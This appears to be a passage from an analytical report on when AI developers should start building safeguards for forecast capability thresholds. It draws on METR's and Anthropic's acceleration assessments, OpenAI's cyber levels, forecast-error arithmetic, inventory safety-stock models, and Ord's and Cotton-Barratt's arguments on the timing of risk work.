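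The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's separate assessment, released the same day, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. It found that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If errors in this ratio are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

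The estimated speed-up also depends on which models and years it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the earlier pace METR measured, the same recent progress would give a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

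METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times, out of the estimated 1.9. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those answers little weight, and researchers who work 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training runs.

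### Ord's lower reading and Greenblatt's forecast

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same scores that progress accelerated by a factor of only about 1.4. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. On his account, if the forecaster allows for that jump, the trend line after it is less steep.

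This matters to a planner because a jump and a steeper trend can produce the same score but different arrival dates. In the running example, the best model scores 52 in month 12. If a new model adds 12 points at once and progress stays at 2 points a month, the score in month 18 is 76. It is also 76 if there is no jump but progress speeds up to 4 points a month. The remaining 24 points take 12 months at 2 points a month, so the threshold arrives in month 30 in the first case. At 4 points a month they take 6 months, so it arrives in month 24 in the second. A planner can tell the two cases apart if there are enough scores between months 12 and 18, but not if only one or two models appear in that time.

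Several pieces of evidence favour the steeper trend. Because of the unreleased models that came after Mythos, METR considers a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, concedes that a jump at Mythos is a defensible reading of the released models, but argues that it fails once the unreleased ones are included. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That may be true, but readers outside the company can't check it, so they can still reasonably give Ord's reading some probability.

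Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. The top of his range is also the lowest value that METR said would not surprise it, so his error is large if METR's central estimate is right and small if the true value is near the bottom of METR's range. For a threshold like this one, a forecast made less than a year ahead by someone who studies the quantity closely was still inaccurate.

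### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the paperwork for selling shares. It filed the first version, *Form S-1* (2026), with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Zinner, who compares the wording of the three versions, reports that the company warned in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet designated any current model as having met the threshold, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reports.

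On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it expected later models to do, not on what it had observed in the models it already had. The day before, it had written in the system card for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration concerned the trend across models, including future ones. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been reached.

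These are the candidate arrival dates:

| Basis | What it implies about arrival |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, 14 August | not yet by mid-July |
| METR's review of the private figures (1.97) | possibly by 15 July |
| METR's benchmark estimate (1.9, interval 1.5 to 2.8) | about October, or slightly later |
| Ord's reading (about 1.4) | not yet |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | not by this model |
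| Anthropic's amended filing, 10 November | met, from expected progress |

The dates from 15 July to 10 November span almost four months, excluding people who think the threshold is still ahead. Some METR staff, including Ajeya Cotra, disagreed with Anthropic's earlier position. After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the line. The 4-month floor in the last column of the error table is therefore not pessimistic for a threshold of this kind.

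Benchmark scores appear only after researchers have done the work, so a company that waited for benchmark trends would act too late. Letting a forecast trigger the threshold avoids that delay, but any error in the forecast then becomes an error in the date the threshold is reached. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's forecast. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not share, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

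More evidence may come from a report that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the report would appear within weeks and cover how fast the company is progressing internally and where it stands against its policy. A week later, Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy pages and found no separate announcement that the company had met the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic described itself as still "evaluating the implications".

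An outside planner who took the August report at face value had 88 days between reading "less than a factor of 2" and reading that the threshold was met. That is less than a quarter of a 12-month lead time.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's decisions about its cybersecurity thresholds came faster and with less public argument. On 5 February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level, as a precaution. On 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", and 25 days later, on 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level. By comparison, the earliest and latest dates for Anthropic's threshold are almost four months apart.

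Part of the difference comes from the definitions. OpenAI had to decide whether one existing model could do certain things, which testers can try. Anthropic had to decide whether the pace of progress had doubled and why, and testing a single model can't establish that. OpenAI also treats a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out. This sets an early date for safeguards to take effect, but it sometimes restricts a model that turns out to be below the threshold.

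The "High" level could serve as a warning for "Critical", but only six months passed between the "High" designation on 5 February and the day OpenAI could no longer rule out "Critical". A developer that began a 12-month safeguard for "Critical" on the day of the "High" designation would have finished in February 2027, six months too late. The true warning may have been even shorter, because OpenAI applied "High" as a precaution and models may have reached that level only after February, and because Astra may have reached "Critical" before anyone tested for it.

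## How to calculate the latest safe start date

If a planner can't rely on an earlier threshold to give 12 months' warning, they have to calculate the start date from the forecast. This requires the lead time, the error curve and the miss probability they will accept. I assume a miss probability of 5%, because choosing one means weighing the downsides of starting early against those of waiting.

### The rule

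Work that starts today finishes in *L* months, and it finishes too late if the threshold arrives before then. The central forecast puts the arrival *h* months away, so a miss means that the threshold arrives at least *h* − *L* months early. If the errors are bell-shaped with a typical size of *s*(*h*), the chance of a miss depends on how many typical errors fit into that gap:

(*h* − *L*) / *s*(*h*).

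Write *z* for the number of typical errors that corresponds to the accepted miss probability. It is 1.28 for a 10% chance, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. The latest safe start comes when the gap has shrunk to exactly *z* typical errors, which is when

*h* = *L* + *z* × *s*(*h*).

The last term is the margin. The remaining time *h* appears on both sides because starting earlier means relying on a longer-range forecast, which has a larger error.

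The rule also works without a formula, for a forecast of any shape, including one published as a range. The planner finds the date by which there is a 5% chance that the threshold will have been reached, and starts work one lead time before it. For example, the 95% interval of Pimpale and colleagues' February 2025 Cybench forecast began in April 2026, which left about a 2.5% chance that the threshold would be reached earlier. A planner who accepted that risk and needed 12 months would have had to start by April 2025, two months after the forecast and 20 months before its central date.

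### Solving it for a 12-month safeguard

Suppose the safeguard work takes 12 months and a forecast made 12 months ahead has a typical error of 4 months. These numbers are illustrative, as are the start dates calculated from them. Suppose also that error grows with the square root of the forecast distance, as it does when it comes only from independent monthly surprises. A forecast made *h* months ahead then has a typical error of 4 × √(*h*/12) months.

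The latest safe start is 20.6 months before the central date, which allows 12 months for the work and a margin of 8.6 months. The margin is 1.645 times the typical forecast error at the start date. It has to be calculated in steps because an earlier start means a longer forecast, which has a larger error. The 12-month error of 4 months gives a margin of 6.6 months and a start 18.6 months before the central date. A forecast made that far ahead has a typical error of 5.0 months, so the miss probability would be about 9%. Recalculating the margin with the larger error moves the start to 20.2 months, and repeating the calculation gives 20.5 and then 20.6, where it stops changing.

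If error grows in proportion to distance, it is a third of the remaining time. The rule becomes *h* = 12 + 0.548*h*, which puts the latest safe start 12/0.452 = 26.6 months before the central date. The margin is now 14.6 months, longer than the 12 months of work. Both curves give the same error at 12 months, so a planner who has records only of 12-month forecasts can't tell which start date is right.

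The accepted risk also matters more when forecast error grows linearly. Accepting 1% instead of 5% moves the start from 20.6 to 25.6 months with square-root growth, and from 26.6 to 53.4 months with linear growth.

The 4-month input is somewhat optimistic compared with past technologies. Farmer and Lafond's noise and improvement rates imply a one-year timing error of 5.8 months for transistors, 6.6 for hard disks and about 12 for DNA sequencing, even for a forecaster who knew the true trend. With the transistor figure, the latest safe start moves to 25.9 months before the forecast date if error grows with the square root of time, and 57 months if it grows linearly.

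The bell curve overstates the chance of a very early arrival, which makes the square-root answer slightly too cautious. The exact distribution for a continuous random walk gives a start of about 19.0 months instead of 20.6.

### When no start date is early enough

If forecast error grows linearly, starting one month earlier adds a month but also increases the margin. When the error is a third of the remaining time, the margin grows by 0.55 months, leaving a net gain of 0.45 months. When the error is half the remaining time, the net gain is only 0.18 months. Once the error exceeds 1/1.645 of the remaining time, or about 61%, the margin grows faster than the time gained, and no start date brings the probability of a miss down to 5%.

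Starting earlier still lowers the risk in that case, but only towards a limit. If the error is 70% of the remaining time, a 12-month safeguard started 36 months out has a miss probability of 17%, and starting even earlier can't reduce it below about 8%. The planner has to accept more risk or shorten the work.

Planning is harder when the trend's slope drifts, because forecast error then grows as the distance to the power 1.5. The margin eventually grows faster than the lead time, so starting earlier stops helping. With the same 4-month error at 12 months, the longest safeguard project a planner could finish at 5% risk takes 5.9 months, and it would have to begin 17.7 months before the forecast date.

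The 61% limit comes partly from the bell curve, which allows the threshold to arrive before today. At the limit, 5% of the curve lies in the past. Suppose instead that the errors are proportional, so that the threshold is as likely to take 1.4 times as long as forecast as to take 1/1.4 times as long. The spread is roughly the same as with an error of one third, but some start date always works. The threshold then has a 5% chance of arriving within 58% of the forecast time remaining, so the planner starts 20.8 months before the forecast date instead of 26.6.

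The August 2021 MATH forecast is a reason not to rely on the gentler, proportional curve. The forecast implied that the 50% milestone would take 45 months, but it took about 10, an error of 78%. The proportional curve gives an arrival that early a chance of less than one in 100,000, while the bell curve gives it about 1%. One such miss doesn't show that errors this large are typical, but if they were, 12 months of work could never meet a 5% limit.

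### The two planners in numbers

The fixed-date planner and the re-forecasting planner both accept a 5% risk, and both have a 12-month job and a forecast arrival in month 36. Only the re-forecasting planner can use a later forecast, which has a smaller error. The months in brackets assume that the central date doesn't move.

| | Square-root growth | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error 36 months out | 6.9 months | 12.0 months |
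| Fixed-date start, before the central date | 23.4 months (month 12.6) | 31.7 months (month 4.3) |
| Typical error at the re-forecasting start | 5.2 months | 8.9 months |
| Re-forecasting start, before the central date | 20.6 months (month 15.4) | 26.6 months (month 9.4) |
| Time gained by re-forecasting | 2.8 months | 5.2 months |

Re-forecasting lets the planner start about three to five months later, a modest gain for a job that takes twelve months. Under square-root growth, variance falls by the same amount each month, so 57% of the original variance remains when the re-forecasting planner has to start. The gain is larger if the first forecast looks further ahead. A planner who fixed the start date 60 months before the central date would have to start 26.7 months before it under square-root growth, or 44.9 months before it under linear growth. With re-forecasting, the start would stay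 at 20.6 or 26.6 months before the central date, respectively.

The gain from re-forecasting can also be close to zero. The error curve worked out earlier for the running example has larger errors: 6.7 months at a distance of 12 months and 14.4 months at a distance of 36. On that curve, the re-forecasting planner has to start 35.3 months before the central date and the fixed-date planner 35.6 months before it. Both have to begin within the first month, so neither has time to wait for a better forecast.

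The re-forecasting planner's figures are based on a continuously updated forecast. If the forecast is updated quarterly, the planner sometimes has to commit before the next update, which makes the start only slightly earlier. For example, a start scheduled when 24 months remain falls 21.3 months before the central date instead of 20.6.

A larger problem is that the forecast date can move earlier between updates. With 25 months remaining, the latest safe start is 3.5 months away, so the planner waits for the next update, which should show 22 months remaining. The forecast date typically moves by about 2 months in a quarter. If it moves 2 months earlier, the planner starts at once with 20 months left and a 6% probability of missing the deadline. If it moves 6 months earlier, 16 months remain and the probability is 19%. Over many such cases, the re-forecasting planner's actual risk is therefore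 somewhat above 5%.

### What a late start does to the risk

The rule gives one date, but a planner may already have passed it or may be under pressure to delay. The next table uses the same illustrative inputs to compare start dates. The second column shows the probability of a miss if forecast error grows with the square root of time. The third shows how long, on average, a miss would leave the model past the threshold without a finished safeguard. The last shows the probability of a miss if the error grows linearly.

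| Remaining time at the start | Miss probability, square-root growth | Average gap if there is a miss | Miss probability, linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2% | 2.0 months | 7% |
| 20.6 months | 5% | 2.2 months | 10% |
| 18 months | 11% | 2.4 months | 16% |
| 15 months | 25% | 2.7 months | 27% |
| 12 months | 50% | 3.2 months | 50% |
| 9 months | 81% | 4.2 months | 84% |

Later months of delay add more risk than early ones. Cutting the lead time from 24 months to 20.6 adds about one percentage point of risk per month, while cutting it from 15 to 12 adds about eight points per month. The gap after a miss grows much more slowly, from 2.0 months to 3.2 over the first year of delay, so most of the added harm comes from misses becoming more likely.

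The growth law matters most for early starts. A planner who assumes square-root growth and starts at 20.6 months has a 10% risk of a miss if growth is actually linear, twice the accepted level. The two columns are almost the same at 15 months and identical at 12, because a start with no margin has a 50% chance of a miss whatever the size of the forecast error.

### Shortening the work

Waiting for better forecasts can't reduce the error below its level at the lead time. In the example, the planner has to start at least 12 months before the safeguard is needed, so anything learned after that comes too late to change the start date. The forecast error 12 months ahead is 4 months, so a planner who accepts a 5% risk needs a margin of at least 6.6 months.

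A shorter lead time lets the planner commit later, on a better forecast, so it reduces both the work and the margin:

| Lead time | Start, square-root growth | Margin | Start, linear growth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.8 months | 6.8 | 13.3 months | 7.3 |
| 12 months | 20.6 months | 8.6 | 26.6 months | 14.6 |
| 24 months | 35.3 months | 11.3 | 53.1 months | 29.1 |

If forecast error grows with the square root of time, cutting the work from 12 months to 6 allows it to start 7.8 months later, with 1.8 of those months coming from the smaller margin. If error grows linearly, the work can start 13.3 months later, and more than half of that gain comes from the smaller margin. When the threshold is 36 months away, a 24-month safeguard has to start within three weeks under square-root growth. Under linear growth, its latest safe start date was 17 months ago.

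Halving the typical forecast error delays the latest safe start date by less than halving the lead time does. If the safeguard work still takes 12 months, halving the error at every forecast distance would allow a start 4.9 months later with error that grows as the square root of time, and 10.0 months later with error that grows linearly. A developer also has more control over its own work than over the noise in AI progress. It can write the design, hire the engineers and build the test systems in advance, so that less work remains when the start date arrives.

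Companies that order goods for a selling season face a similar choice. *To Wait or Not to Wait* (Wang and Tomlin, 2009) models a firm that may order only once. If the firm waits, its demand forecast improves, but the goods may arrive late. One example is American textile wholesalers, whose Chinese suppliers have a typical lead time of about three months. A shorter lead time lowers the firm's expected cost only if the firm updates its forecast; otherwise it just shifts the order date. With updating, each further cut in lead time saves more when the lead time is already short.

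The square-root column shows the same pattern. Shortening a job from 24 months to 12 reduces the margin by about 0.22 months for each month cut, and shortening it from 12 months to 6 reduces the margin by about 0.31. A planner who fixed the date 36 months out would have a margin of 11.4 months regardless of the lead time.

Wang and Tomlin prove that the firm can choose its order date at the outset, because new information about demand changes how much it should order but not when. This result depends on the season starting on a known date, so it doesn't apply to safeguards. A safeguard planner is forecasting the date when the capability will arrive, so every revision can change the latest safe start date.

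### A floor under the error

Neither a shorter lead time nor a better forecast removes the error floor. Adding it to the error curve as before gives these start dates, in months before the central date:

| Lead time | Growth | No floor | Floor of 2 months | Floor of 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | square-root | 12.8 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| 12 months | square-root | 20.6 | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| 24 months | square-root | 35.3 | 35.8 | 37.3 |
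| 6 months | linear | 13.3 | 14.7 | 17.7 |
| 12 months | linear | 26.6 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| 24 months | linear | 53.1 | 53.5 | 54.7 |

A 4-month floor moves the start of a 24-month job about two months earlier and that of a 6-month job more than three months earlier, so shortening the work reduces the margin by less than it would without a floor. With square-root growth, cutting the job from 12 months to 6 reduces the margin by 1.2 months with the 4-month floor and by 1.8 months without it. Even a finished safeguard would have to be switched on 8.6 months before the central date, because the planner can't be sure that models haven't already crossed the threshold.

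Uncertainty about the lead time enters the formula in the same way. If the work takes 12 months on average but typically runs over or under by 3 months, and this variation is unrelated to the pace of AI progress, it acts like a 3-month floor and moves the start to 22.2 months. If the work usually overruns, *L* itself is larger. For example, if safeguards planned for 12 months take 15 on average, *L* is 15, and the start moves to 24.4 months even without an allowance for variation.

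### The parallel with safety stock

Inventory planners solved a version of this problem long ago. A shop that waits four weeks for a delivery has to order on a forecast of four weeks' sales, and it keeps extra goods in case the forecast is too low. The APICS Dictionary, as quoted in ASCM's *Safety Stock*, defines this extra as inventory carried to protect against forecast errors and fluctuations in demand or supply. The classical formula is

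safety stock = *Z* × *σ* × √*L*,

where *σ* is the typical error of a one-week forecast, *L* is the lead time in weeks and *Z* plays the same part as *z* here. If the weekly error is 50 units, the lead time 4 weeks and the accepted risk of running out 5%, the shop holds about 165 extra units.

The safeguard margin has the same form, but it is measured in time. Each extra month of margin means the planner has to commit a month earlier, which makes the arrival forecast worse, whereas an extra box of stock doesn't make the sales forecast worse. This is why *h* appears on both sides of the safeguard rule, and why there may be no safe start date for a safeguard, although a shop can always order more stock.

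The square root in the classical formula depends on assumptions that often fail. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) tested them on four years of weekly forecasts for 153 products at a consumer goods company. For about half of the products, an error one week tended to be followed by another in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.35. When errors persist, the total error grows faster than the square root for a while, and the formula sets the stock too low.

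The same could happen with AI progress. Suppose a planner gets the 4-month error by scaling up a one-month forecast's error with the square-root rule, but surprises in consecutive months have a correlation of 0.35, which fades steadily as the months get further apart. The latest safe start is then about 25.6 months before the central date, five months earlier than the rule gives.

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues also measure each error from the forecast that was available when the company placed the order. Later forecasts are more accurate, so using their errors would make the stock too small. The same shortcut gave a start of 18.6 months in the safeguard example. In a simulation, the researchers' full method, which also adjusts for skewed errors, bias and changing variance, cut average inventory by 9.9% without a statistically significant fall in the share of demand served. They could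 leave out uncertainty about delivery times because it accounted for less than 4% of the total variance at this company. A developer building a new kind of safeguard has no comparable record to show that uncertainty about build time is small.

### When the uncertainty resolves

How much a planner gains by waiting depends on how large the uncertainty is and when it resolves. In *Modeling the Evolution of Demand Forecasts*, Heath and Jackson (1994) built a model of this for factories and warehouses, called the Martingale Model of Forecast Evolution. A martingale is a series whose expected next value equals its current value, as a good forecast's should. A company can use past forecast revisions to estimate how much uncertainty each month of waiting usually removes, and then simulate how much stock it needs.

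According to Kai Jiang's lecture summary of the paper, about 62% of the variability in one product's sales was resolved only in the month of sale under the company's traditional forecasts, and 38% a month earlier. In an example from a new statistical method with a four-month horizon, only 12% was left for the month of sale. In the simulations, the company could cut its safety stock with the new method without losing much service, while cutting it under the old method brought little benefit. If the company has to commit a month ahead, it can use only the information that arrives by then.

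*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) gives an extreme case of a forecast that stays uninformative until late. It simulates a series that keeps 80% of its last value each period, and forecasts the probability that the value in period 40 will fall below a certain level. That probability hardly changes until about period 25. A planner who needed 20 periods of lead time would have to commit by period 20, and would have learned almost nothing by waiting until then.

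The start rule assumes that uncertainty shrinks along the error curve as time passes. If error grows with the square root of time, variance falls evenly, so the first 12 of 36 months remove a third of it. If error grows linearly, those months remove 56%, which is why re-forecasting gained more in the linear-growth column. If the threshold depends on a discovery, the variance doesn't fall until the discovery happens.

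Acting on a better forecast also takes spare capacity. *Analysis of a Forecasting-Production-Inventory System with Stationary Demand* (Toktay and Wein, 1999) adds limited production capacity to the same forecast model. The factory needs more stock when more variability is unresolved at the start of the forecast period, so a better forecast reduces the stock it needs. This benefit vanishes as the factory approaches full use, because it has no spare capacity to respond. A fully booked safeguard team has the same problem. If it learns in month 12 that the threshold is coming sooner, it still can't start until its other work is finished, so the wait belongs in *L*.

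In most of Toktay and Wein's simulations, using a wrong model of demand raised costs more than ignoring the forecasts from a correct one. Similarly, in the safeguard example, a planner who uses the right error curve but never re-forecasts starts 2.8 months earlier than necessary and keeps the risk at 5%. A planner who re-forecasts but assumes that error grows with the square root of time, when it actually grows linearly, starts six months too late and doubles the risk.

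An inventory planner can find such a mistake by comparing the promised 5% with how often the shop runs out over many weeks and products. But a developer reaches each capability threshold only once, and one success or failure is very little evidence of whether its 5% was right.

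## The cost of starting early against the cost of waiting

The 5% miss probability behind those start dates was an assumption. To choose the figure properly, a planner has to compare the cost of having a safeguard ready a month early with the cost of having it ready a month late.

Early work can target the wrong threat or the wrong kind of model. A team might build filters for short chats and then find that the danger comes from agents working unattended for days. Early work also takes money and engineers away from work on current threats. Once the safeguard is finished, the team has to retest it against each new model, even though no model is yet dangerous enough to need it.

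If the safeguard is late, the developer can release the model without it, hold the model back and lose revenue, or hurry the work and accept a weaker safeguard. The developer will tend to choose the option that harms its own interests least, even though another might be better for everyone else.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose every month that a finished safeguard waits for its threshold costs 1 unit, and every month that a model is past the threshold without a safeguard costs *r* units. The planner is considering whether to start a month later. Write *p* for the miss probability. If the threshold arrives after the safeguard is ready, which has probability 1 − *p*, the delay saves 1 unit. If the threshold arrives first, the delay adds *r* units. Delay therefore pays as long as 1 − *p* is greater than *p* × *r*, and the two sides are equal when

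*p* = 1/(1 + *r*).

This is the best miss probability for a planner who expects no further news. The table converts it to start dates for the 12-month safeguard, using the same illustrative inputs as before (a typical error of 4 months when forecasting 12 months ahead). The last two columns show months before the central date.

| Cost of a late month (*r*) | Best miss probability | Start, square-root growth | Start, linear growth |
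|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| 19 | 5% | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| 99 | 1% | 25.6 | 53.4 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 32.3 | none |

In an invented example, a developer pays $2 million a month to keep a finished safeguard up to date and would lose $30 million a month by holding back a release. Then *r* is 15, the best miss probability is about 6%, and the best time to start is 19.9 months before the central date under square-root growth. If the developer would release the model anyway, and each unprotected month would cause an expected $190 million of harm to others, *r* is 95 and the best time to start is 25.5 months before the central date. A developer that counts only its own losses therefore starts more than five months later than a planner who counts everyone's losses.

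Nobody can measure *r* precisely, but a rough figure is often good enough. If the true *r* is 19 and the planner uses 9, the expected cost is only about 8% above the minimum. Larger errors add more, especially when the figure is too low. Using 3 adds about 77%, while using 99 adds about 16%. A planner who is unsure should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

### When lateness could be catastrophic

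The rule assumes that harm builds up month by month, but a thief could copy a model in one night, so a short gap could do as much damage as a long one. Suppose any miss does the same harm, however long it lasts. Delaying the start by a month then adds expected harm equal to that amount times the chance that the threshold arrives in that month. At 20.6 months ahead, this chance is about 2%, so 20.6 months is still the right lead time if a miss is as bad as 48 months of being early. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 months of being early, the right lead time rises to about 30 months. These answers depend on the far tail of the error curve, where there are almost no past forecasts to check it against.

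People may also disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible at all. Because expected cost rises in proportion to *r*, a planner who is unsure should use the probability-weighted average of the candidate values. Someone who gives *r* = 3 a 90% chance and *r* = 999 a 10% chance gets an average of about 103, almost all of it from the 10% chance. That person starts 25.7 months before the central date, compared with 15.0 months for someone certain that *r* is 3.

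A weakness of this rule is that whoever claims the largest *r* sets the start date. If *r* is infinite, the accepted miss probability is zero, so the planner has to start work on every threat today, and the rule no longer helps to choose between them. A planner with a limited team can still choose by asking which use of the team's time lowers the total chance of a miss the most. Suppose two threats each need a 12-month safeguard, one with 24 months remaining and the other with 15. Under square-root growth, a three-month delay raises the miss probability by about 3 points for the distant threat and by 25 points for the near one, so the near threat comes first whatever *r* is.

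The rule can also be used to infer a company's ratio from its planned start date. A company that plans to start 15 months before its central date is acting as if starting a month too late is three times as bad as starting a month too early. Critics can ask it to defend that ratio even if nobody agrees on the true one.

Delaying the model's release until the safeguard is ready limits *r*, but only if the developer keeps to the delay despite commercial pressure and the model is not dangerous before release.

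### What waiting is worth

The cost-ratio rule leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to make an irreversible investment as a "real option", similar to the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so an investment has to be worth somewhat more than its cost before it makes sense to go ahead.

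Suppose a safeguard project can't be stopped once it begins, and *r* is 19. With 20.6 months remaining, the expected benefit of waiting another month equals the expected harm. During that month, the forecast date typically moves by about 1.2 months. If it moves later, 20.8 months remain at the end of the month and the planner can keep waiting. If it moves earlier, 18.4 months remain and the planner starts at once. A planner who has already started can't delay the project when the forecast moves later, so it is better to wait a little past the break-even point.

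Continuously updating the forecast brings a modest gain. The best start moves from 20.6 months to about 20.0 under square-root growth, and from 26.6 to about 24.4 under linear growth, where each month adds more information. In both cases the miss probability at the start is about 6% instead of 5%.

In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr show why the value of waiting depends on what the next update is likely to reveal. They imagine two officials, each facing a Category 3 hurricane 36 hours away with a 30% chance of bringing hurricane-force winds. In Miami, forecasts will barely improve over the next 12 hours, so the official may as well order an evacuation now. In Norfolk, Virginia, forecasts will improve sharply within 6 to 12 hours, so it could be better to wait 12 hours and order a faster evacuation if the storm doesn't turn away. Regnier and Harr add that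 officials can't realistically calculate the exact best moment during a real storm, because they can't put numbers on all the costs and possible forecasts.

Waiting has less advantage if the team can pause. A planner who starts at 20.6 months and then sees the forecast date move later can stop work and lose only part of what the team has spent. Pausing still wastes some effort, because engineers move to other projects and have to relearn the work when they come back.

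Waiting is also worth less when the work itself improves the forecast. A team that begins by building a test for the dangerous ability learns how close current models are to having it, while a planner who waits does not. With a smaller forecast error, the rest of the work can start later, so a few weeks of measurement could be worth the effort.

If the threshold depends on a discovery that could come in any month, the option to wait has almost no value, because waiting gives no information about when the discovery will come.

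### Ord's case for leaving direct work until later

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) is about when people should do different kinds of work on risks that could destroy humanity's future. He imagines someone who spends a decade making AI safer and then learns that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was critical, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He calls this problem nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help, so other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

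A planner who knew the arrival date exactly could still build the wrong safeguard by starting too early to see what was needed. This risk, nearsightedness, raises the cost of each early month in the cost-ratio rule. If it doubles that cost, *r* falls from 19 to 9.5, and the start moves from 20.6 months before the forecast arrival to 18.5.

Ord also gives reasons to do some work early:

- Changing course pays more the sooner it happens, because everything that follows goes in the better direction.
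- Skills and organisational improvements last, so people who gain them early use them for longer.
- Some work produces more workers or money later. He suggests that one early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some projects have stages that have to follow one another, as a skyscraper's floors do, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He calls this serial depth.

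He guesses that specific research done far in advance could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early.

For a safeguard planner, choosing the threshold sets the course of later work, and building test systems is a lasting improvement. Serial depth, meaning how much of the work must be done in sequence, affects the lead time most directly. It is also the factor Ord is least sure of. The business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most, which is long enough to cover a 12-month safeguard.

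Ord's preference for delaying direct work depends on how far away the risk is. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then a quarter of a century away. When a capability threshold is only 12 to 36 months away, the planner can already study models close to the ones that will need the safeguard, so waiting does much less to reduce nearsightedness. By Ord's argument, direct work becomes relatively more valuable as the threat approaches.

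### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepts much of Ord's argument but adds that nobody knows when the risk will arrive. Only the people working now can help if it comes early, whereas many people will have had time to work on it if it comes late. Extra work usually adds less when a lot has already been done, so an hour aimed at the early case can be worth more than that case's low probability suggests.

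He compares work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years out. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, he expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the effort. Going from one year of work to two then helps as much as going from ten to twenty, and one extra unit is worth 1/*x* when the total effort is *x*. His formula is

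value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ relevance to later) × (total effort if later ÷ total effort if soon).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, which makes work on early arrival about three times as valuable as work on later arrival, even though early arrival is much less likely. A different model assumes that extra work now attracts more work later, and that the total grows exponentially until the solution is needed. In that model, 0.22 is multiplied by 3, the ratio of the work already done on the two problems. The result is 0.66, which makes work on later arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

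Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates differ enough that they could reverse the answer. Using the lowest estimate of every factor in the formula gives about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. He concludes only that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other, and that early scenarios may be getting too little attention.

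Cotton-Barratt's argument applies more strongly to research on safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build than to engineering. A research problem of unknown difficulty may be solved in the first few months of work, but a security system that is half built when the threshold arrives may not stop anyone. For a job with a known 12-month plan, the start rule already accounts for early arrival through the miss probability.

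He also suggests that people who accept the arithmetic may still start too late because they dislike looking foolish. In hindsight, an unlikely event that didn't happen seems never to have been possible. A planner who follows the 5% rule has the same problem. In 19 cases out of 20 the safeguard is ready before anyone needs it, by about nine months on average in the running example, and those months will look like waste to a manager reviewing the project afterwards. The manager should judge the start date by what the planner knew when choosing it.

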